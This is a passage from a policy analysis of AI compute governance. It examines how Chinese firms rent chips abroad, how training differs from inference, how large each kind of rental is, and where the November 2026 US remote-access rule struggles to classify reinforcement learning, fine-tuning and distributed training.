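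The same article has stronger evidence that inference capacity is scarce. From 16 November 2026 DeepSeek capped free users' conversation length and daily use to save its chips for paying customers. It was short of chips and data centres, and renting capacity abroad would relieve the shortage and free chips at home for other work. DeepSeek already switches chips between uses: in 2025 it moved some of them to research and training every night, when demand for its chatbot fell. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent. The estimate does not separate training from inference, and any split would soon change because the chips can do either.

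### Ord's argument that inference weakens compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power it uses, and most such rules have focused on training. In February 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that growth in inference could disrupt this approach. He revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

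Ord starts from an estimate that using ten times as much computing on an answer improves it about as much as using three to ten times as much computing to pre-train the model, until the gains level off. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) Laws in Europe and California apply special duties to models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like a 10^27 model if it used 10,000 times as much inference. This assumes that extra inference substitutes fairly well for pre-training. At the low end of the estimate, the same increase would only bring the model to about 10^26.

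Ord also argues that inference can run in many places at once, so governments cannot find it by watching the largest data centres, and many more companies can supply it. He concludes that customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls are all likely to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. For example, the US rule of November 2026 adds up the computing power that restricted customers receive at one data centre or across "linked" ones that share their work, according to WilmerHale. Separate copies of a model do not need to share anything, so data centres running them may not count as linked.

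Ord wants to keep training thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training. He suggests testing models with a large inference budget, or adding a lower threshold for models that developers have prepared to reason at length.

Part of Ord's analysis strengthens the case for controlling chips. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and stolen or downloaded weights are less useful without the chips to run them. A country that already has good weights could therefore still be limited in how much it can do with them. Ord's paper gives reasons to believe that inference is harder to monitor, but also that it is no less important.

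Some papers draw more hopeful conclusions from the same trend. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy demand for inference may drive users to large cloud providers, which could then check who they are. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud companies track when inference on a closed model exceeds the computing used to train it by a set amount. The paper concedes that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, since the provider would have to learn what its customers are doing. On a bare server, the provider would not know which model was running. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are still a useful first filter but that inference needs separate rules.

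Who is right depends on what the user wants. Ord worries about someone who uses 100,000 times the usual computation on a few important tasks, such as getting information about a weapon. For the 1,000-token exchange on a 100-billion-weight model described earlier, that would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in under six hours at peak speed. Rules that count chips will not detect this. But serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, and the consultancy's experience suggests that small, scattered rentals are an expensive way to get them. A company would therefore have good reason to rent from a few large providers, which could be required to check its ownership.

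### Inference as ordinary commerce, and where that stops being convincing

Most rented inference is routine. Companies use it to summarise documents, answer customers and check code, and they keep no model weights when the contract ends. Chinese models are a normal part of this trade. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (2026) puts their share at roughly 61 percent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models.

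Controls on Chinese developers' rentals would also do little to keep their models off the market. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, and DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer has made that cheaper. Hosting still takes computing power and expertise, as Thibault Jaigu of the routing company Requesty told Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*. If Malaysian data centres stopped renting to DeepSeek, they could offer its models themselves. DeepSeek would lose the revenue and some control over its service, but its users would lose very little. A company under such controls can also fall back on weaker chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes work on running that 1.6-trillion-weight model on H20s, which have less computing power and memory than Nvidia's newer chips.

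BIS accepted a small part of the commercial argument in its November 2026 rule, which exempts computing power used only for recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption excludes anything that generates new content, so a Chinese retailer's shopping chatbot counts towards the limit just as a surveillance system would.

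The commercial view is most convincing for rentals of up to a few hundred H100s or their equivalent. The consultancy's four H200s and DaoCloud's 24 B300s are in this range, and DaoCloud's rental is about a tenth of the rule's 12,000,000 TPP. Rentals of this size free up few chips and cannot train a leading model in a reasonable time. Some can still be used to do harm, but counting chips would not identify them.

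Between several hundred and a few thousand chips, the form of the rental matters as much as its size. DeepSeek ran its entire worldwide service on 1,814 chips in early 2025, and a foreign company might want that many to sell a popular chatbot. If the company uses dedicated endpoints, the provider runs the serving software and can see that the chips are answering users. If it rents bare servers, it can use them for training whenever demand is low, as DeepSeek did overnight, so the contract's commercial description is a poor guide to how the chips will be used.

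The strategic view is much stronger above roughly ten thousand chips, even if the chips are used only for inference. That much capacity can support a national AI industry or a large surveillance programme, and it frees a similar number of chips in the customer's own country for training. Token counts would be a poor basis for these thresholds because they go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's V4 models need 73 percent fewer operations per token than V3.2, according to NVIDIA, and a cached token takes almost no computation. Output from a rental of any size could also be used to train another model, which makes the rental's purpose harder to classify.

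## Training tenancies: the customer rents enough chips to build a model

A training tenancy is a rental of many linked chips, reserved for one customer for weeks or months and large enough to train a substantial model. It is the form of remote access closest to owning the chips.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes one such rental. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, which could have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. They used the data to train a model there and later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

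Five features set a training tenancy apart. The customer rents many chips, has exclusive use of them, and keeps them for weeks or months. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 300 servers would have about 2,400. Fast links join the chips so they can work on a single calculation. When the rental ends, the customer takes the model's weights.

Other services share some of these features. A company that runs a popular chatbot may rent thousands of chips for years, but it could do the same work with small groups of chips in several countries. A provider may also train a model to a customer's specifications and keep the weights on its own servers, which is closer to fine-tuning through an API.

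### How thousands of chips train one model

A large model does not fit on one chip during training. The chips have to hold the weights, the latest corrections to them and a running record of past corrections, which together take more than a terabyte for a model with 100 billion weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore spread each copy of the model over dozens of chips and run many copies at once. Each training step then goes as follows:

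1. The software divides a batch of text, often millions of tokens, among the copies.
2. The chips that share a copy read their part of the text and predict each next token. Each chip holds only some of the weights, so they pass intermediate results to one another many times.
3. The chips work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, a number for each weight that indicates how to change it to reduce the error.
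4. All the copies exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every chip applies the averaged correction to its share of the weights, and the next step begins.

No copy can move on until it has the average, so the slowest chip or link sets the pace for the whole cluster.

Round numbers are enough to estimate how much a slow link delays training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A batch of 10 million tokens on a 100-billion-weight model therefore takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed would finish it in about 1.7 seconds.

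In each training step, every copy of the model has to share gradients for 100 billion weights, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. If 64 chips hold a copy, each chip sends about 6 gigabytes. Links of 50 gigabytes a second, a common speed in H100 clusters, carry this in an eighth of a second. Links a tenth as fast need 1.25 seconds. If the chips waited for the slower links, the step would take about 2.9 seconds, cutting their effective speed from 35 percent of peak to about 21 percent. The customer would pay for about 65 percent more chip time to train the same model. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending data while the chips are still computing.

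The slowdown is far worse between cities. If the customer rented 5,000 chips in each of two cities, each site would have to send 200 gigabytes to the other at every training step. Doing that without slowing the training would take a connection of more than 900 gigabits a second. On a 10-gigabit line, each exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle 99 percent of the time.

Developers can reduce this traffic by training copies of the model separately for many steps and exchanging corrections less often, though the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, mentions training across more clusters as one way developers could keep scaling up their runs. For now, a customer that can get all its chips in one place has good reason to do so.

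Customers reserve chips for long periods partly because finishing a training run in fewer days would require more chips. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Large runs also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The software regularly saves the model's state so that engineers can replace a failed machine and restart, which is much easier if the customer has reserved spare chips nearby.

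### Calculating the size of a run

The total computation in a training run is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve on useful work. It falls when chips wait for data from memory or from each other. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on H800s. That is below Epoch AI's usual figure, in part because H800s have slower links between chips than H100s. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because much of that work is inference.

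DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and used about 2.79 million chip-hours. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1,360 hours, which is 57 days or 4.9 million seconds. An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At full speed the run would have come to:

2,048 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (4.9 × 10^6) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

At 15 to 35 percent utilisation, the chips' peak capacity of about 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The size of the model and its training data give a second estimate. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chips must have run at about 33 percent of peak.

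The formula also gives the size of the rental needed to reach a compute target. At 35 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or 33,000 H100s for 100 days. It would cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its $5.6 million estimate for V3.

### What each scale of rental can produce

| Scale | Example | Chips and time | Approximate FLOP |
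|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of chips | s1, early 2025 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | 10^19 |
| Hundreds | SmolLM3, July 2025 | 384 H100s, 24 days | 2 × 10^23 |
| A few thousand | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s, 57 days | 3 × 10^24 |
| Tens of thousands | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days | 1 to 5 × 10^26 |
| A hundred thousand or more | Grok 4, July 2025 | a cluster of about 200,000 chips | 5 × 10^26 |

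With tens of chips, a customer can adapt a model that someone else trained. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions made s1 by taking a model published by Alibaba and fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took about seven chip-hours, and almost all the computing behind the result had gone into Alibaba's original training run.

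A few hundred chips are enough to train a small model from scratch. SmolLM3, from the AI company Hugging Face, has 3 billion weights and can run on a laptop. It did well against other models of its size, but Hugging Face did not build it to compete with leading models.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best evidence that a few thousand chips can do much more. In DeepSeek's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and DeepSeek later built its R1 reasoning model from it. But the example is now two years old. Leading models have since improved, and Grok 4 used about 150 times as much computation. Chips have also improved, so 2,048 of Nvidia's B200s could repeat V3's training run in about 25 days.

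GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a run on tens of thousands of chips. OpenAI did not disclose the cluster's size, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate, which draws partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The FLOP figure comes from the formula, assuming 35 percent utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative.

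Elon Musk's company xAI passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 with Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took that much computation to train. xAI then trained Grok 4 with its Colossus cluster in Tennessee, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The developers of this year's strongest models have not disclosed how much computation they used. Unofficial estimates, which depend on guesses about the hardware, put the largest runs a little above 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 330,000 H100s or 150,000 B200s for 100 days.

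Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though it estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Very few models had reached 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, but Epoch AI projected that about 30 would exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

American companies are the largest tenants. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rent nearly all of their chips. Some suppliers also compete with their tenants. SpaceX, which now runs the Grok models, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A very large training tenancy is therefore normal business, and its size alone does not show whether the United States wants to restrict the customer.

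### Experiments can take more than the final run

The figures above cover only the run that produced the finished model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data, and may train whole models that it never releases. Sholto Douglas, who researches reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has called such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

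Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went on the final runs of the models they released:

| Company | Spending on computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

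The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing in Hong Kong. The final runs' shares of those totals are less certain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training computation, and leaving out that model family would lower the company's share to about 12 percent. The estimates also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably higher.

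DeepSeek's $5.6 million has the same limitation because it leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before the successful run, as Allen pointed out in *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern as the other three companies', developing V3 would have taken four to ten times the chip-hours of the successful run, or roughly 12 to 29 million. This range is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the total.

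A company that is catching up might need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, so Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion.

Many experiments are small and independent of one another, so a developer could run them on several modest rentals and use a large linked cluster only for the final run. MiniMax's filings state that it relies entirely on cloud services for its research computing, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its research computing. For companies like these, access to rented chips affects nearly every stage of building a model.

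### Chinese companies' rentals abroad

The Wall Street Journal has done much of the reporting on these rentals, often relying on anonymous sources. Its reporting gives a good idea of the size of the deals but less detail about what the customers did with the chips.

An early case came to light in August 2024. NDTV, summarising the Journal, reported that Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, had persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for more than 300 H100 servers in Brisbane. Three weeks after entering the data centre, the servers were running AI work for a company in Beijing. The report did not identify the company or describe the work.

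Huang and Lin also reported that, in the Malaysian case, the company's engineers had spent over eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be difficult once they were abroad. The company had first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Nvidia and its sellers began to check end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to sign through a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) reported that the Malaysian authorities were looking into the story. The customer's name and the model's purpose remain unknown.

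INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged a newer and more powerful rental. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for about $100 million, but only after the server maker, Aivres, had found INF Tech as a customer. The 2,304 chips were going into a Jakarta data centre in October 2025.

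Accounts of what INF Tech wanted the servers for differ. According to ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*, a Russian summary of the Journal's investigation, the company would train models for finance and health care, including drug development. But Indosat said INF Tech used the servers only to run AI products adapted for Indonesia and Southeast Asia, which would be inference. INF Tech said it did no military research. These descriptions date from when the servers were being installed, so they are better evidence of what the company planned than of how it used them.

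Larger deals followed. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Tan does not say what the chips are for, but notes that Alibaba and ByteDance had been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Much of the region's new capacity will go to Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. A customer with a contract that long can train several generations of models and use the chips for other work between runs.

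ByteDance's plan in Malaysia is the largest of these cases. Reuters, citing the Journal, reported in March 2026 that the company was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems, or 36,000 B200s, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them for AI research and development outside China and to meet global customer demand, which means both training and inference. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025 and had already made initial payments for the Blackwell systems. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

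The formula gives an idea of what these rentals could do if every chip worked on a single run at 35 percent utilisation:

| Rental | Equivalent in H100s | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,200 | about three weeks | 21 months |
| Tencent, Japan | 34,000 | three to four days | 14 weeks |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 82,000 | a day and a half | six weeks |

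Tan judged that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune leading models but far too few to train new ones. This is right for the very largest runs, since training a model the size of Grok 4 would take INF Tech almost nine years. But the chips could train a capable general model from scratch, because they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, in about two months.

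Tencent's and ByteDance's deals are much larger, and either could in principle support a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a few months. The reports do not establish that all of the chips would be linked as one cluster, and ByteDance, at least, planned to use some of its capacity to serve customers.

King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent. The low figure matches the reports that IAPS cites. The high figure estimates all the capacity available to rent worldwide, so it is the most that Chinese companies could have rented and does not show how much they did rent. King thought the true number was probably near the low figure if press reports were accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million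 H100-equivalents in all, including rented chips, or about an eighth of the world's supply. These totals do not show whether overseas chips stay at the locations listed in their paperwork. Indonesian police have been investigating that question in the case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026).

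Chinese companies have good reason to look abroad for computing power. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

All three rentals in the table are well above the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP. The rule has already affected at least one deal. Moonshot AI had signed a $150 million contract for access to Nvidia B300s in Indonesia but walked away after the rule came out, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The service was due to start as early as 2027, and Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with the usual 15 percent or so.

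## Activities that are both training and inference

ByteDance planned to use rented chips in Malaysia both for research and for serving customers, so a rule that banned training but allowed inference would have restricted only part of the rental. Such a rule is even harder to apply when a single job includes both training and inference.

A regulator could classify a job as training or inference by its purpose (building a model or using one), by the form of the computation (only running a model, or also calculating updates to its weights), or by what the customer keeps (new weights or only outputs). The three tests give the same answer for a chatbot or an ordinary pre-training run, but often give different answers for the activities below.

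| Activity | By purpose | By form | By what the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Training | Mostly inference, measured in chip time | New weights |
| Writing training data with one's own model | Training | Inference | Text |
| Tests and research experiments | Either | Both | Mostly findings |
| Fine-tuning | Training | Training | Changed weights |
| Updating a model while it serves users | Both | Mostly inference | Outputs and changed weights |
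| Training across several sites | Training | Training, in pieces | New weights |

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this after pre-training, and it was central to training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

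*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes one such run, which started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In each round the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics and programming problems, 4,096 in all. A checker gave each correct answer 1 point and each wrong one 0, with a small deduction for missing a requested length. The software then compared each attempt's score with the average for its problem. If 4 of the 16 were correct, the average would be 0.25, so a correct attempt would count as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The training chips used these values to make eight updates to the weights, then sent the updated weights to the machines that wrote the attempts.

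If all 16 attempts earn the same score, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The team discarded such groups and generated more. Problems that a model nearly always fails therefore take a lot of inference for each useful update.

Writing the attempts is inference, and it runs on servers much like those behind a chatbot. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on a later model from the same company, Prime Intellect, describes standard servers with added commands for loading new weights.

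Several groups have measured how much of the training work is generation. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took when training a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 86 works on the subject and adds new measurements. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents, give the number of machines in each role.

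| Source | Share devoted to generation | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 66 to 72% | Time |
| Gholipour and colleagues, own tests | 49 to 58% | Time |
| *Olmo 3*, 32-billion-weight model | 71% (20 of 28 servers) | Machines |
| *Olmo 3*, 7-billion-weight model | 78% (7 of 9 servers) | Machines |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | about 82% | FLOP, as reported |
| *Maco-RL* | 33 to 38% | Chips |

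Generation usually takes more than half, but the share depends heavily on the task. Gholipour and colleagues' figure rose from 49 to 58 percent when the model wrote longer answers, and earlier studies they surveyed found more than 90 percent for very long answers. Counting machines can also understate the imbalance. In the larger Olmo 3 run, the eight update servers spent three quarters of their time waiting for attempts. The Olmo 3 report gives the ratio of inference to training as about five to one, but its figures work out to ten to one.

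Counting operations instead of hours can reverse the result. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so a run that trained once on every token it generated would spend three quarters of its operations on training. Generation would still occupy the chips for longer, because they spend much of that time waiting for memory. Jaghouar and colleagues report 4.5 times as many FLOPs for inference as for training, but that ratio probably reflects discarded attempts and the machines' rated speed more than the arithmetic they performed. A rule permitting any job that is mostly inference could therefore allow or forbid the same run, depending on whether the regulator counted hours or operations.

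The two halves of the work can also take place in different countries. For INTELLECT-2, volunteers around the world generated the attempts and one trusted cluster made the updates. Sending 62 gigabytes of new weights to the volunteers took an average of 14 minutes. Meanwhile, their machines kept generating attempts with weights from two rounds earlier, and in tests on a small model even a four-round delay did not hurt training. The run improved QwQ-32B only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, partly because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The run is therefore better evidence that the method works over the internet than that it produces much stronger models.

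A Beijing company could use the same arrangement, updating the model on its own chips at home and renting only the generating machines in Malaysia. If each attempt were 10,000 tokens long, a round of 4,096 attempts would produce less than 200 megabytes of text. The Malaysian provider would supply only inference, and its customer would take away only text. The rental would count as training under only one of the three tests, the one based on purpose.

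### Writing training data with one's own model

A developer can also write training text with its own model or one it has downloaded. No model provider can then refuse the prompts, as one could if the developer were distilling a model through another company's API. For part of Olmo 3's training, its developers collected 200,000 prompts and generated two answers to each, a good one from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B and a poor one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. They then trained their own model to prefer the good answers.

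This work can take few chips. At the output speed DeepSeek reported for its H800 servers in 2025, 26 servers with 208 chips could generate a trillion tokens in a month. Those chips have about a quarter of the aggregate TPP that triggers the November 2026 rule. Larger models would generate text more slowly, and a developer would discard some of it.

The chips never compute weight updates, and the customer keeps only text, so this is inference in both its computation and its output. A rule could cover it only on the basis of its purpose, which may not exist yet when the chips do the work. For example, the Olmo 3 team took some of its training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Those conversations were ordinary inference when they took place, and became training material only when somebody decided to use them.

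### Tests and research experiments

Developers choose how to train a model by running many smaller tests. For one stage of Olmo 3, the team first tested individual data sources by training on samples of 5 or 10 billion tokens. It then trained on complete mixtures of 100 billion tokens, trying five candidates before choosing one. These jobs were training in form, because the chips calculated corrections and changed weights throughout, but the team mainly wanted to know which data worked best.

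A rule based on what the customer keeps would therefore have to specify whether temporary weights count. If they didn't count, a developer could do much of its research on rented chips without falling under the rule and move only the final run elsewhere. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took less than a quarter of the research computing budget at each of the three companies they studied.

Evaluation, the testing of a finished or partly trained model, is computationally a form of inference. Before reinforcement learning on the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team had it try each problem eight times and removed the problems it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time. A bank choosing between two chatbots might run much the same computation without intending to train anything.

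AI agents that do research combine training and inference in one job. Such an agent reads earlier results, writes code, starts a training run, checks the scores and decides what to try next. Its reading and writing are inference, while the runs it starts are training. A customer could host the agents on rented chips abroad and have them start experiments on its own chips at home. The rented chips would then produce only text and code. This could be valuable to a company short of chips, since better-chosen experiments waste less computing time. The Olmo 3 team reported that reinforcement learning experiments were so long and expensive that it couldn't test every choice of data and method.

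### Fine-tuning and continual updating

Fine-tuning counts as training under all three tests, but it can take very little computation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, pre-trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it into a chatbot on 14.8 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 64 H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed could do in just over three days. The chatbot scored 26.3 percent on a mathematics test, against 10.7 percent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. A ban on training with no minimum size would cover this job and far smaller ones, including a start-up's weekend of fine-tuning on eight chips.

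A company can also keep changing a model while customers use it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system that a company could adapt for this. A small group of servers updates the weights and sends them to a larger group that generates text. After each update, the larger group recalculates its saved intermediate results so that unfinished answers stay consistent with the new weights.

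If the larger group answered customers, the customers' ratings could be used as the scores. Almost all the chip time would go to inference, and the purpose would be to run a commercial service, but the company's model would change slightly each day. Under a test based on new weights, the whole service might count as training. Exempting small daily changes would avoid this, but a year of them could add up to a much better model.

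### Training across several sites

If chips in distant cities exchange corrections over a slow link at every training step, they sit idle almost all the time. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, avoids most of this delay by having each site start with the same weights and train alone for many steps. The sites then exchange the differences between their starting and current weights, average them, and apply the average as one large correction.

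Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can run up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the earlier example of two 5,000-chip sites on a 10-gigabit line, the chips would compute for about 850 seconds and then exchange data for 160, so they would be idle at most 16 percent of the time. But the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as giving up a third of the training computation.

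Covenant-72B is one of the largest published runs of this kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained it over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, then compressed its update to the model to less than a hundredth of its full size and uploaded it. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The model answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

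These results are impressive for slow links, but LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and is a weak baseline. The pre-training run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But 20 participants with eight B200s each would have had about 5.8 million TPP in total, less than half the November 2026 rule's limit, so the entire run could have fitted into a single rental that needed no licence under that limit.

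Resilience to hardware failure is one reason large companies develop the technique. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which no site waits for the others, so a failure stops only one group of chips. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40 percent with one group to 86 percent with 16 groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-weight model trained in one of them across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

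Power supply is another reason to distribute training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first.

Epoch AI doubts that networks of small contributors will catch up with the leading developers this decade, because it doubts they can gather enough chips to keep growing at their recent rate. The computation in the networks' largest training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, the gap would close in about five and a half years. In late 2025, the largest network Epoch AI found had about a 300th of the computing power of a leading data centre.

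That forecast matters less for a company that can rent several clusters. Five rentals of 700 H100s would each fall below the November 2026 limit if BIS counted them separately. Together they could in theory repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about five weeks, or seven with the slowdown from training across eight sites. This is an extrapolation, since Covenant-72B used only about a seventh as much computation as V3.

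This activity counts as training under all three tests, so the difficulty is in judging its size. Each provider hosts what appears to be a modest job, but every site ends up with a full copy of the model, and the customer needs to take the weights from only one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large single sites have appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. The November 2026 rule partly addresses the problem by counting linked data centres together, which would include five clusters training one model. Applying the rule would require someone to know that the clusters were working together.

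### Defining training by its result or counting capacity

A rule-writer who accepts that these activities overlap has two main options. One is to define training as any work that produces new or changed weights. The other is to ignore the type of workload and measure how much computing power the customer gets.

The best argument for the first option is that the customer still has the weights after the rental ends. The definition would exclude ordinary chatbots and document services, even very large ones. It would also cover reinforcement learning and training across several sites without relying on the customer's stated purpose.

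US regulators have used versions of this idea. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, directly controlled the weights of certain advanced models. The November 2026 rule does not control weights directly, but according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a licence for remote access used to train or supply models for restricted customers. This requirement matters when a foreign company trains a model itself and hands it over, because the Chinese recipient may never have used the chips.

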